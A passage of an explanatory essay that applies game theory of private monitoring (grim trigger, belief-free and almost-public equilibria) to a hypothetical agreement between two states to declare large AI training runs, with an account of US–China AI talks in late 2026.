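# Private monitoring through national intelligence and why it strains cooperation on AI

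## Perfect, public and private monitoring, and how they arise in AI agreements

Private monitoring is a term from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide. It describes a lasting relationship in which each party gets its own imperfect information about the other's conduct and does not know what information the other has. Firms that secretly agree to keep prices high are in this position when they suspect one another of discounting, and so, often, are governments that sign arms agreements. Each government uses its own satellites, intercepts and informants to judge whether the other side is keeping its word, and keeps most of what it learns secret.

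Governments that agreed to restrain artificial intelligence would face the same problem. Developers produce the most capable AI models through training runs, long computations in which many specialised chips adjust a model's internal settings. These runs use a lot of hardware and electricity, so proposals for international agreements often include a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a developer would have to declare a run or would be barred from doing it.

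The running example is an imaginary agreement in which two states, A and B, promise to declare to each other every training run above a compute threshold. There are no inspectors, and each state checks the other with its own intelligence agencies. "A" and "B" stand for the officials who decide policy on each side.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The states interact in rounds of, say, six months. In each round, a state either cooperates, by declaring every run above the threshold, or defects, by hiding at least one. The table gives A's payoff first and B's second.

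| | B declares | B hides a run |
|---|---|---|
| **A declares** | 1, 1 | −*l*, 1 + *g* |
| **A hides a run** | 1 + *g*, −*l* | 0, 0 |

Here *g* is the extra gain from hiding a run while the other side declares, and *l* is the loss from declaring while the other side hides. Both are positive. A does better by hiding whatever B does. If B declares, A gets 1 + *g* instead of 1, and if B hides, A gets 0 instead of −*l*. The same is true for B, so in a single round both hide and get 0, although each would get 1 if both declared. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and they usually add the condition that *g* − *l* is less than 1, so that two states taking turns hiding would do worse than two that always declare.

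Repetition changes the calculation, because a state that cheats today can lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. How much that loss matters depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It reflects impatience and also the chance that the relationship breaks off before the next round comes. The bluntest strategy that exploits the future is the grim trigger: cooperate until the first sign of cheating, then defect for ever. If both states follow it and both stay honest, each expects 1 + δ + δ² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − δ). A cheat gets 1 + *g* once and nothing afterwards. Honesty therefore pays as long as

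1/(1 − δ) ≥ 1 + *g*, which is the same as δ ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*).

With *g* = 1, a state has to give the next round at least half the weight of the present one. With *g* = 4, it has to give the next round at least 0.8 times that weight. The threat is credible because, once the other side has turned to hiding for good, hiding is the best reply. The two strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither state can gain by changing its own strategy alone. The loss *l* drops out of the condition only because each state here knows exactly when the other has stopped cooperating. A state that is unsure may keep cooperating after the other has stopped, and it then loses *l*.

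Two features of AI affect these numbers. The first is delay, because a round lasts as long as a state needs to notice cheating and respond. Suppose a government values a benefit one year away at 0.8 of its value today. If the government takes a year to notice and respond, δ is 0.8 and cooperation survives any *g* up to 4. If it takes two years, δ falls to 0.64 and the limit on *g* falls to about 1.8.

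The other is whether the states have future cooperation to lose. If both knew which round was the last, each would cheat in it, and would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the start. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins." A government that took this literally would set *g* very high and δ low, since a decisive lead would end the game. No improvement in monitoring would fully make up for that.

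### Three monitoring structures

So far we have assumed that each state sees exactly what the other did. In practice, each state observes a signal of the other's action, and that signal may be wrong. Cooperation depends on how accurate the signal is and who else sees it.

Under perfect monitoring, every player sees exactly what the others did. For example, two petrol stations at the same crossroads post their prices on roadside boards, so if one cuts its price, the other can see the change within the hour.

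Under public monitoring, all players see the same signal, which may be wrong, and know that they all see it. For example, a few mining companies might agree to limit their output. None can see how much the others mine, but all can see the market price. If the price falls, one of them may have sold more than it promised, or customers may be buying less. No company can be certain which, but each knows that the others have seen the same fall.

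Under private monitoring, firms have no shared price to observe. Suppose two cement suppliers quote prices to builders one at a time, and one of them quietly gives a builder a discount. Its rival doesn't see the invoice, only a drop in its own sales, which could equally be due to a slow month. The discounter can't see the rival's order book, so it doesn't know whether the rival has grown suspicious. *Introduction to Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (Kandori, 2001) lists this kind of secret price-cutting as an application of the theory, along with trade in goods of uncertain quality.

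Noise makes cooperation harder to sustain even when the signal is public. Suppose a joint inspectorate sends governments A and B the same report each round. Let *p* be the chance of a false alarm when both have been honest, and *q* the chance of an alarm when one of them has hidden a run. If both play the grim trigger on the report, an honest pair expects V = 1/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)) each, and neither gains by cheating as long as *g* ≤ δ(*q* − *p*)V. Take δ = 0.9, *p* = 5% and *q* = 60%. A false alarm then ends cooperation after 20 rounds on average, which lowers V from 10 under perfect monitoring to about 6.9. The largest gain from cheating that the arrangement can deter falls from *g* = 9 to about 3.4.

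In this equilibrium, neither state ever wants to cheat, so when an alarm comes, both governments can infer that it is false. They still have to punish, because if they let alarms pass, a state could cheat and count on the same forgiveness. If *g* is small enough, they can limit the punishment to a few rounds instead of continuing it forever. Either way, they start and stop punishing together because they see the same report.

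Now imagine that each state has its own agency instead of the inspectorate, with the same error rates and independent errors. In a round in which both states are honest, there is a 0.25% chance that both agencies raise a false alarm and a 9.5% chance that exactly one does. Nearly every false alarm therefore reaches only one government, and if that government retaliates, it looks to the other like the first to cheat.

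Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any mutually beneficial outcome. Economists had these theorems for public monitoring well before they knew much about private monitoring. Kandori attributes the mathematical difficulty of the private case to the players' lack of common information. By 2001, after a few years of rapid progress, theorists had shown that cooperation was possible in some classes of games with private monitoring. These results don't cover every such game, and an agreement between states may not resemble the games they do cover.

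### Common knowledge

A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. In espionage, it is easy for some of these conditions to hold without the rest, as when two states both know a fact but neither knows that the other does.

Suppose A hides a training run and an informant tells B. Both governments now know of the violation, but A does not know that B knows, and may well plan its next hidden run as if nobody had noticed. Suppose next that A has a source inside B's agency and learns of the leak. A now knows that B knows, while B still thinks its discovery is secret. If A then stops hiding runs, B may believe A has decided to honor the agreement, when A actually stopped for fear of exposure. To ensure that each government knows what the other knows, B would have to do something like show the evidence to A's delegation, and it could lose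 the informant as a result.

Common knowledge helps the parties coordinate. If B suspends its own declarations for a year over a violation that both have discussed openly, A can recognise the suspension as a penalty and expect it to end. If B does the same because of a secret report, A sees only that B has stopped declaring. A may guess the reason if it did cheat, but it has no basis for a guess if the report was false.

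Under public monitoring, the signal is common knowledge, but whether anyone violated the agreement may not be. Two governments can both read an inspection report and know that the other has read it, so each knows what evidence the other has. The honest government may still be unsure whether anyone cheated.

### Secret and shared signals in the declaration agreement

The example contains some signals of both kinds. The declarations are shared, because A sends them, B receives them, and each knows that the other has the text. Developers' public announcements are also shared, such as the release of a new model with a figure for the computation used to train it. If the two states later added joint inspectors, the inspectors' reports would be shared too. Shared signals have a weakness here, because the party under suspicion writes many of them, and a state that hides a training run will also leave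 it out of its declaration.

The signals that could contradict a declaration would mostly be secret. They include intercepted messages between engineers, reports from an employee working for a foreign intelligence service, data from inside a developer's network, and military satellite images. Some of these come from what are known in arms-control treaties as national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection. B would know what its agencies had found but not what A's had found about B, and each side would have reason to keep the other uncertain about how much it can detect.

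Commercial satellite images fall between public and private monitoring. Either government can buy an image of a new data centre, but neither can be sure that the other has bought it or that the other's analysts interpret it the same way. The image becomes a public signal, in the game-theoretic sense, when both governments are known to have seen it, for instance after one hands it to the other at a meeting.

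In the standard model, each player knows its own actions. But when private companies do the training, a government might not know of every large run on its own territory, and B's agencies could conceivably learn of a breach in A before A's leaders did. A's officials would then take B's accusation for a false alarm and sincerely deny it.

### US–China cooperation in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China have a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and some statements of principle, but no agreement of this kind.

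The current contacts began at a summit in Beijing in May, where the two countries agreed to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials think such talks give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. If so, the talks also inform each side's private assessment of the other, whether or not they build trust. Economic officials have led much of the work. Lonergan describes a meeting in New York before Xi Jinping's state visit in September, where the American side, led by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed a mechanism for notifying each other of AI incidents that affect national security. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (Global Times, 2026) reports that, according to China's commerce ministry, a first AI dialogue had already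 taken place as part of that month's trade consultations.

The state visit of 23 to 25 September turned this into a joint commitment. The Chinese list of results, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two items but called AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

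A message through the channel would be a shared signal, since both governments would know that it had passed between them. It would cover only what the sender chose to report, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. Lonergan points out that the arrangements have no means of verification or enforcement and would not restrain either side's development. She classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to reduce opacity between rivals, rather than as arms control.

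Bessent set modest aims for the November talks in a speech on 10 November. The two sides would share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

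Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to always remain under human control. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent was more specific, saying that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

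The Chinese account of the meeting includes the general principle of human control but does not mention military operations. Two states need common knowledge of a rule before they can have common knowledge of a violation, and the published versions of this rule differ. Neither government has explained how the military understanding will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November. Foreign agencies would find such a rule very hard to check, because a strike that a human approved may look the same from outside as one that a machine launched.

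Neither Xinhua's account nor Bessent's remarks included any limit on developing or training AI models. In the week of the meeting, Washington tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce are up for decision.

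## Theory: why evidence that only one side holds is hard to act on

When an alarm reaches only one of two governments, it has to work out alone what the other side did, what the other side knows, and whether to retaliate. Game theorists have proved that the obvious rule, to cooperate until there is evidence of cheating and then stop, fails when each side's evidence is secret. They have also found strategies that keep cooperation going, but these are odd enough to raise doubt about whether a government would ever follow them.

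### Noisy signals that both sides see

The payoffs and error rates in the laboratory experiment of Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2015), *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, also suit the agreement between A and B. The gain from hiding a run and the loss from being the only one to declare are equal, *g* = *l* = 5/14, or about 0.36. The discount factor δ is 0.9. In every round, each side's agency gets a signal about the other side, which is either good (the other side declared everything) or bad (it hid a run). Each signal is wrong with probability ε = 0.1 in either direction, and the two agencies' errors are independent.

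With these numbers, the grim-trigger condition under perfect monitoring, δ ≥ *g*/(1 + *g*), becomes δ ≥ 5/19, or about 0.26. States with a δ of 0.9 meet it easily, and full cooperation is again worth 10 to each.

Suppose next that the signals are noisy but public, so that both governments see both agencies' findings. Under the grim trigger, they stop cooperating at the first bad signal about either side. If both are honest, the chance of at least one false alarm is still 19% a round, and each government expects a value of 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.81) ≈ 3.7, about 37% of the value of full cooperation. The grim trigger is still an equilibrium, but a wasteful one. The governments could do better by punishing less. If they held a shared lottery after each round with a bad signal, and ended cooperation with a probability of about 6%, the threat would still deter hiding and the value would rise to about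 91% of that of full cooperation.

As with the joint inspectorate, both governments see the bad signal and stop cooperating at the same time, so A gains nothing by continuing alone, even when it is sure the alarm was false.

### Why a single secret alarm should be ignored

Now let each government see only its own agency's signals, and suppose that both plan to follow the grim trigger on them.

At the end of the first round, A's agency reports that B hid a run. A knows B's plan, and under that plan B certainly declared, so A has to conclude that its agency is wrong. A also can't infer from this report what B's agency reported, because the two agencies' errors are independent. There is a 90% chance that B received a good signal about A and is about to declare again.

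If A carries out its threat, it probably gains a little in the next round, but B's agency probably notices, and B then stops cooperating too. A's expected payoff is about 1.3 if it punishes and about 3.6 if it ignores the signal and continues as though it had been good. A knows that B has been honest, so punishing would only start a feud. A therefore won't punish, and B can work that out in advance. But if A ignores bad signals, B risks nothing by hiding a run in the first round, so the plan can't be an equilibrium.

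Waiting for two or three bad signals in a row doesn't help. Until the first round in which A's conduct is supposed to depend on its signals, both sides have followed fixed plans that the other could predict, so everything A's agency has reported about B is noise. A therefore expects the same conduct from B whether the reports were good or bad, and its best choice is the same in either case. The argument fails only if A is exactly indifferent between declaring and hiding. Hitoshi Matsushima proved the general result in 1991, as Sekiguchi (2000) reports in *On the Role of Mixed Strategies in Repeated Games*. With independent private signals, players who never randomise must in general play an equilibrium of the single-round game in every round, which in the prisoner's dilemma means hiding every run.

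A might try to solve this problem by binding itself in advance, for instance with a law that makes retaliation automatic, but the law would have to be triggered by a secret report. B could not tell whether A had received one, so it could not tell whether A was obeying the law.

It also matters that the errors are independent. If both agencies tended to raise false alarms in the same rounds, a bad signal would suggest to A that B had received one too and was about to retaliate. Bhaskar and Obara show in *Belief-Based Equilibria in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Private Monitoring* (2000) that cooperating with certainty, and punishing with certainty after a bad signal, can be an equilibrium if this correlation is strong enough.

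### Punishing out of doubt

The proof depends on A being certain that B complied, and real governments are never that sure of each other. Suppose A thinks there is a 5% chance that B hid a run, and then receives a bad signal. The probability that B cheated and A gets a bad signal is 0.05 × 0.9 = 4.5%, and the probability that B complied and A gets one anyway is 0.95 × 0.1 = 9.5%. Given the bad signal, the chance that B cheated is therefore 4.5/14, or about 32%. A is now much more suspicious, but B is still about twice as likely to be innocent as guilty.

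A suspicion of 32% is too low for A to retaliate. The decision depends on whether B will go on cooperating, which requires that B was honest and also received a good signal about A. The chance of both is about 61%. A loses about 2.5 if it abandons a partner that would have gone on cooperating, but only about 0.4 if it trusts a partner that has already turned to hiding. A should therefore keep declaring unless the chance that B is still cooperating falls below about 13%. A patient government has so much to lose from a feud that moderate suspicion isn't enough to make it act.

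Sekiguchi (1997), in *Efficiency in repeated prisoner's dilemma with private monitoring*, was the first to show that two players with private signals can come close to full cooperation, provided that they are patient, errors are rare and the payoffs meet a certain condition. Bhaskar and Obara later removed the condition on payoffs. In Sekiguchi's construction, each player secretly chooses at random at the start between the grim trigger and cheating in every round, with probabilities that make the other player indifferent between the same two plans. Each player then has enough doubt about which plan its partner chose for a bad signal to carry information.

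The construction works only for players who are not too patient, since very patient ones would forgive, as A does above. Players with a δ of 0.9 can still use it if they split the relationship into separate games. They treat rounds 1, 10, 19 and so on as one game and rounds 2, 11, 20 and so on as another, and they react to a signal only within its own game. With nine such games, the discount factor inside each is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. Bhaskar and Obara's formulas then give each government a 79% chance of starting on the grim trigger and a 21% chance of cheating from the start. One bad signal in the first round lowers A's estimate that B will cooperate next time from 79% to about 27%. The threshold for continuing is now 79%, so A turns to hiding out of self-interest.

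The initial doubt wears off after many good signals, but a bad signal can then raise a new one. If A sees a bad signal after a long run of only good ones, A's agency may have made an error, or B's agency may have made one a round earlier, so that B stopped cooperating and A's agency is right. Each explanation requires exactly one mistake, so they are equally likely. Sekiguchi uses this symmetry to show that A should think it at least as likely as not that B has stopped cooperating.

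In theory, the arrangement is worth about 68% of full cooperation. The same nine-way split would raise the value of the grim trigger with public signals from 37% to about 89%, so keeping the signals secret still loses about 21 percentage points. The arrangement looks worse in practice, because if a round lasts six months, a government that receives an alarm waits four and a half years before acting on it. Each government also joins the agreement knowing that there is a one-in-five chance that the other is cheating from the first day, and the equilibrium depends on that chance.

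Aoyagi and colleagues point out that the mixture can also describe a population in which some players are conditional cooperators and others always cheat, with no player randomizing. A would then be unsure which type of government B is. The share of cheats would still have to be about right, because A ignores alarms if it is too confident in B and never starts declaring if it is too suspicious.

### Retaliating at random

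Michele Piccione published a different solution in 2002, and Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki followed that year with a simpler construction. In their solution, called a belief-free equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal whatever the other has privately seen, so the players' beliefs about that don't matter. *A Simple Exposition of Belief-Free Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Olszewski 2007) gives a version in which players remember only the last signal, and the same idea applies to A and B.

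Let *p* now stand for the probability that B declares after a good signal about A, and *q* for the probability that B declares after a bad one. (In the example of the joint inspectorate these letters stood for alarm rates.) Suppose that A is thinking of hiding a run. It gains *g* at once, whatever B does, because *g* = *l*. Hiding raises the chance that B gets a bad signal from ε to 1 − ε, an increase of 1 − 2ε. A bad signal lowers the chance that B declares in the next round by *p* − *q*. A partner that declares is worth 1 + *g* more to A than one that hides, again whatever A does, and A discounts the next round by δ. The gain and the expected loss are equal when

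*g* = δ(1 − 2ε)(*p* − *q*)(1 + *g*),

which gives

*p* − *q* = *g*/[δ(1 − 2ε)(1 + *g*)].

With the numbers above, the gap is 0.263/(0.9 × 0.8), or about 0.37. B could, for example, always declare after a good signal and 63% of the time after a bad one. A is then indifferent between declaring and hiding in every round, so it is willing to randomise in the same way, which keeps B indifferent too. Both governments get about 95% of the value of full cooperation, even though one signal in ten is wrong and neither ever learns what the other has seen.

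The formula implies that B should react less strongly when its intelligence is better. The gap would shrink to 0.29 if errors disappeared and grow to 0.49 if the error rate doubled to 20%. When signals are noisy, B often misses cheating, so it has to react more strongly to the bad signals it does get.

Belief-free strategies have an advantage among states that spy on each other. Heller (2017), in *Instability of Belief-free Equilibria*, notes that such a strategy would remain the best reply even if the player using it secretly learned everything the other had observed. If A had a source inside B's agency, the source's reports would give A no reason to change its behaviour. Under Sekiguchi's mixture, by contrast, A would stop declaring as soon as it learned that B's agency had raised a false alarm, before B could retaliate.

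The weakness is that A has no positive reason to cooperate. If B follows the strategy, A gets 95% of the value of full cooperation whether it also follows the strategy or hides a run in every round. The agreement therefore depends on A choosing to cooperate when it would do equally well by cheating. If A does hide a run in every round, B still declares about two-thirds of the time and averages −0.25 a round, which is worse than having no agreement.

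### What the folk theorems cover

Ely, Hörner and Olszewski (2004), in *Belief-free Equilibria in Repeated Games*, worked out exactly which payoffs two players can obtain in belief-free equilibria. The set is large enough for a folk theorem in the prisoner's dilemma but not in most other games, even when errors become vanishingly rare. The folk theorem here therefore depends partly on the structure of the prisoner's dilemma. An agreement in which states have more options than declaring or hiding may not have that structure, although some cooperation may still be possible.

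*The Folk Theorem for Games with Private Almost-Perfect Monitoring* (Hörner and Olszewski, 2006) dropped the restriction to belief-free strategies and obtained a folk theorem for all finite games, with any number of players, that satisfy full dimensionality. This standard technical condition ensures that the players' payoffs can vary independently enough for one player to be punished without punishing everyone. The theorem doesn't require messages between players or a shared lottery, but it does require signals that are almost always right. An error rate of 10% may well be too high for a given agreement.

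Other results allow worse signals. Ely and colleagues describe a theorem by Matsushima that covers the prisoner's dilemma with independent, barely informative signals. The players add a review phase, in which they judge each other on the record of many rounds, so that random errors tend to cancel out. *Efficiency in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Imperfect Private Monitoring* shows that players can get close to full cooperation as they become more patient, even when their signals are both inaccurate and correlated. The signals must still be private enough that A can infer more about what B saw from its own conduct than from its own signal. The widest result for two players covers almost all games and needs no more than a fixed level of accuracy. It works without messages or a shared lottery, but each player's signal must have enough possible values.

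So private monitoring does not rule out cooperation, even with poor intelligence. However, these results show what becomes possible as governments become more patient. Under the agreement, patience means having many rounds to collect evidence before future payoffs stop mattering much. A review of twenty half-year rounds takes ten years, and a government that expected AI to change the balance of power within three years would not wait for the outcome.

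### Equilibria that small changes destroy

Heller asks what happens to a belief-free equilibrium when a few players try a different strategy. He imagines a large population from which pairs are repeatedly drawn to play the game. If everyone starts with the belief-free strategy above and a small group switches to hiding in every round, these newcomers do as well against the original players as the original players do against each other. A newcomer who meets another newcomer gets 0, whereas an original player who meets a newcomer gets −0.25. The newcomers therefore do better on average, and their share grows until nobody cooperates.

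Heller proves that every belief-free equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma in which anyone cooperates is unstable in this sense, and that Bhaskar and Obara's equilibria are too. He leaves open whether an undiscovered mechanism could make cooperation stable when signals are independent and players cannot talk. Known equilibria with strongly correlated signals, or with messages between the players, can meet his test for stability.

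The result applies less directly to two governments than to a population, because a state that tries a losing policy doesn't die out. It still matters when policy changes. New ministers, or an agency with its own ideas, can move away from the prescribed strategy without leaving the government worse off, since the strategy is designed so that every alternative does equally well. The government then has no incentive to return to it, and once its policy has moved far enough, its partner would do better to stop cooperating.

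Cooperation under private monitoring can also depend on exactly how patient the players are. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studies strategies that are optimal for all sufficiently high discount factors at once, so that nobody needs to know the players' exact patience. Many cooperative strategies meet this condition with perfect monitoring, including the grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma, but with independent private signals the only outcome that meets it in the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection.

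B chose the gap of 0.37 assuming that A's discount factor is 0.9. If the true figure is 0.85, A expects to lose about 0.34 by hiding a run and gain 0.36, so it hides every time. If the true figure is 0.95, the expected loss rises to about 0.38. A then strictly prefers to declare, even when it has just received a bad signal about B, so it no longer retaliates and B is free to cheat.

Cavounidis and colleagues mention countries and political parties as players that stand for groups of people with different degrees of patience. Governments fit this description. A finance ministry, a defence ministry and a leader facing an election will discount the future differently, and a strategy that leaves one of them indifferent will look wrong to the others. The theorem assumes that signals are exactly independent, which Cavounidis and colleagues concede is a special case. Agencies that watch different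 data centres in different countries may come close to independence, but some of their errors will probably have common causes.

### How much evidence cooperation needs

All of this concerns how the players use their signals. Another result limits what any strategy can achieve with signals of a given quality. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, proved that in any equilibrium

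gain from deviating ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

Detectability measures how much a deviation changes the odds of the various signals. For a signal with error rate ε, a deviation from declaring to hiding has a detectability of (1 − 2ε)²/[ε(1 − ε)]. Payoff variance measures how much a player's payoff varies over the relationship. The proof relies on the fact that incentives come from future payoffs that depend on signals. If cheating barely changes the signals, payoffs hardly vary, or players put little weight on the future, the threat of punishment can't outweigh a large gain from cheating.

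Detectability falls from about 7.1 at an error rate of 10% to about 0.17 at 40%, when intelligence is only somewhat better than guessing. To offset this drop through patience alone, the discount factor would have to rise from 0.9 to about 0.997. With half-year rounds, a government would have to value a benefit one year away at more than 99% of its value today, instead of 81%.

The bound holds for both public and private signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky derive it for a setting in which a neutral mediator collects every signal and privately advises each player what to do, which is at least as favourable to cooperation as the original game. If the evidence is too weak to meet the bound, sharing it can't sustain the agreement. For public signals, they also show that cooperation is possible when patience and detectability are high enough relative to each other and further technical conditions hold.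 They don't prove this for private signals, so two governments may hold enough evidence between them and still be unable to use it.

For AI agreements, the bound separates two problems that are easy to confuse. If states using satellites and informants can hardly tell a hidden training run from ordinary computing, they need better detection or a faster response. If each side detects hidden runs fairly well but neither knows what the other has seen, better detection alone may not solve the problem.

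### Could a government follow such a strategy?

The economists Olivier Compte and Andrew Postlewaite have complained that equilibria under private monitoring often seem unrealistically complex. *Achieving Sustainable Cooperation in Generalized Prisoner's Dilemma with Observation Errors*, which Sekiguchi co-wrote with Shigenaka, Yamamoto and others, describes earlier work as showing that cooperation can last only in ideal situations. The complaint about complexity fits some strategies better than others. Belief-based strategies require each side to keep revising its estimate of what the other thinks. Under the belief-free strategy with one round of memory, a side simply hides a run with probability 37% after a bad signal.

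No official would have a reason to obey the card. The probability of retaliation is the same whether the government is sure the other side is guilty or sure it is innocent. A cabinet that retaliated only when convinced by the evidence would be acting sensibly by ordinary standards and would lose nothing, but it would upset the balance that keeps the other side compliant.

The governments also could not find the right probability by trial and error. When both sides follow the strategy, B receives a bad signal about A in about one round out of seven, or once every three and a half years. A doesn't know which rounds those were and sees B's response only through another noisy signal, so it would take A decades to tell whether B's rate of retaliation was 37% or 20%.

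Game theorists have a partial answer to the objection that governments don't choose at random. A decision may depend on circumstances that outsiders can't see, such as a quarrel between ministries or a crisis elsewhere, and so look random to the other side even though it isn't. Bhaskar and Obara report that a mixture like Sekiguchi's survives when the model includes private circumstances of this kind. They expect belief-free equilibria to be less likely to survive, and Olszewski notes that other theorists have criticised those equilibria on the same grounds. This favours the strategy in which governments punish because they have become suspicious, which is also closer to how officials would explain their decisions, although that strategy still requires the right amount of suspicion at the start.

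Subjects in Aoyagi and colleagues' experiment still cooperated under private monitoring, so people may not need to solve the theorists' problem exactly. In the model, the only way to punish a hidden run is to hide one. Real governments can also retaliate openly and say why, at the risk of revealing what they have seen and how.

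## Theory: when both sides' intelligence nearly agrees

When two agencies make their mistakes independently, an alarm at one gives no hint of what the other has seen. But rival agencies often have some of the same evidence. If B builds a huge data center for ordinary cloud computing beside a power station, A's analysts may mistake it for an undeclared training site, and B, which knows how the building looks from above, can guess that they have made this mistake. Both governments then have roughly the same signal, although neither has told the other.

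Game theorists call monitoring almost public when each player sees only its own signal but the signals nearly always agree. Cooperation may then work about as well as it does with a joint inspectorate, depending on how far back the players look when choosing their actions and how closely the signals agree when there is an alarm.

### Agreement overall and agreement about alarms

*Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) starts from a game with public signals and replaces them with private ones. Each player translates its private signal into one of the values the public signal could have taken. All players must reach each value together about as often as the public signal took it, and a player who reaches a value must be nearly certain that the others reached the same one. The signals don't have to be accurate, because a false alarm doesn't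 harm coordination if both sides have it.

Suppose A and B each sum up a round in one signal: an alarm if somebody seems to have hidden a run, and an all-clear otherwise. Both work mostly from the same evidence, which points to a hidden run in 10% of rounds when both states are honest, 90% when one hides a run, and 95% when both do. In 5% of rounds, one of the two agencies misreads the evidence, and the error is equally likely to be either agency's. When both states are honest, the signals are distributed as follows.

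| | B has an alarm | B has an all-clear |
|---|---|---|
| **A has an alarm** | 9.5% | 2.5% |
| **A has an all-clear** | 2.5% | 85.5% |

The signals agree 95% of the time, mostly because neither side has an alarm. When A has an alarm, the chance that B has one too is 9.5/12, or about 79%. Two agencies with independent error rates of 10% would agree 82% of the time, but after an alarm at one of them, the chance of an alarm at the other would be only 10%. A government deciding whether to retaliate after an alarm needs to know how likely the other side is to have one too, and the overall rate of agreement is a poor guide to that.

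### Why long memories fail

If the signals have a 95% chance of agreeing in each round, the chance that they have never differed after 20 rounds (ten years) is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Under a rule that depends on every alarm since the agreement was signed, the two governments would by then probably be working from different records. If each government looks only at the latest round, there is a 95% chance that both have the same signal, however long the agreement has lasted and whatever went wrong before.

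Mailath and Morris say that a strategy has bounded recall if it depends only on the last *L* signals, and they prove that such strategies survive a small enough departure from public signals. The proof starts from an equilibrium in which every player prefers the prescribed action to any other by some margin. If the private signals are close enough to public, each player can be nearly certain that the others' last *L* signals match its own. Its expected payoffs then differ from those under public monitoring by less than the margin, so the prescribed action is still best.

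The grim trigger does not have bounded recall, since one alarm determines a state's conduct for ever. Suppose the payoffs and discount factor are those of the previous section and the agencies agree 99.9% of the time. When A gets an alarm and starts hiding runs, there is a 0.5% chance that B got an all-clear and is still declaring. A would do better to resume declaring once that chance exceeds about 9.5%. An all-clear is twice as likely when only A is hiding (10%) as when both are (5%), so each all-clear A then gets roughly doubles the odds that B is still declaring. After five in a row, the chance is about 13%, and A no longer wants to carry out its threat. Closer agreement between the agencies lowers the starting probability, but a longer series of all-clears still raises it above 9.5%.

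The result depends on what the evidence looks like when both sides cheat. If agencies looked mainly for signs that one side was pulling ahead, two hidden runs might cause fewer alarms than one. All-clears would then confirm that B was hiding too, and the grim trigger would survive. Mailath and Morris show that even this exception can disappear when signals have more than two values. For example, if analysts grade their all-clears and one grade is more typical of a rival that is still declaring, a long series of that grade makes A doubt again that B is hiding. They prove that when signals are varied enough, no strict equilibrium can both use a finite number of internal states and let early signals affect conduct indefinitely.

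These failures differ in practical importance. The chance of five all-clears in a row while both states are hiding is about one in three million, so a government that stuck to the grim trigger regardless would lose almost nothing on average. The working paper *Coordination Failure in Repeated Games with Almost-Public Monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2005) describes a more ordinary problem, which arises when states forgive alarms. Suppose each state overlooks its first alarm and starts hiding after its second, however far apart the two are. After a long clean record, A gets its first alarm and is supposed to go on declaring. But over so many rounds, B has probably had a stray alarm that A never saw. B almost certainly shares the new alarm, which would then be its second, and so B is about to start hiding. A becomes less sure of B's record as clean rounds accumulate, and with 95% agreement,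 it takes about 35 of them before B is as likely to have had one stray alarm as none.

Phelan and Skrzypacz (2015), in *Recall and private monitoring*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the signals are close to public. If two histories leave a player with nearly the same beliefs about its partner, but the strategy prescribes a different action after each, the player can't clearly prefer the prescribed action in both cases. They prove that, for a broad class of strategies, a player with *D* internal states can have incentives that are strict by a fixed margin only if it reacts to nothing older than the last *D* − 1 rounds. A government with two modes, declaring and hiding, could therefore react only to the last round.

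### How close the agreement has to be

The simplest rule with a one-round memory is to declare after an all-clear and hide after an alarm. If the signals are fully public, this rule is an equilibrium in the example and gives each state about 62% of the value of full cooperation, compared with 53% for the grim trigger on the same signal. Punishment still lasts 20 rounds on average before an all-clear ends it, because hidden runs on both sides keep setting off alarms.

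With private signals, the two sides don't disagree for long. If A has an alarm and B doesn't, A punishes by hiding a run while B declares. The evidence of that run probably gives both an alarm, and from then on they punish together. But at 95% agreement, A would rather not start punishing. A loses about 2.1 by hiding if B is about to declare, because hiding sets off mutual punishment, but only about 0.2 by declaring if B is about to hide. A should therefore hide only if it is at least 91% sure that B also has an alarm, and it is only 79% sure.

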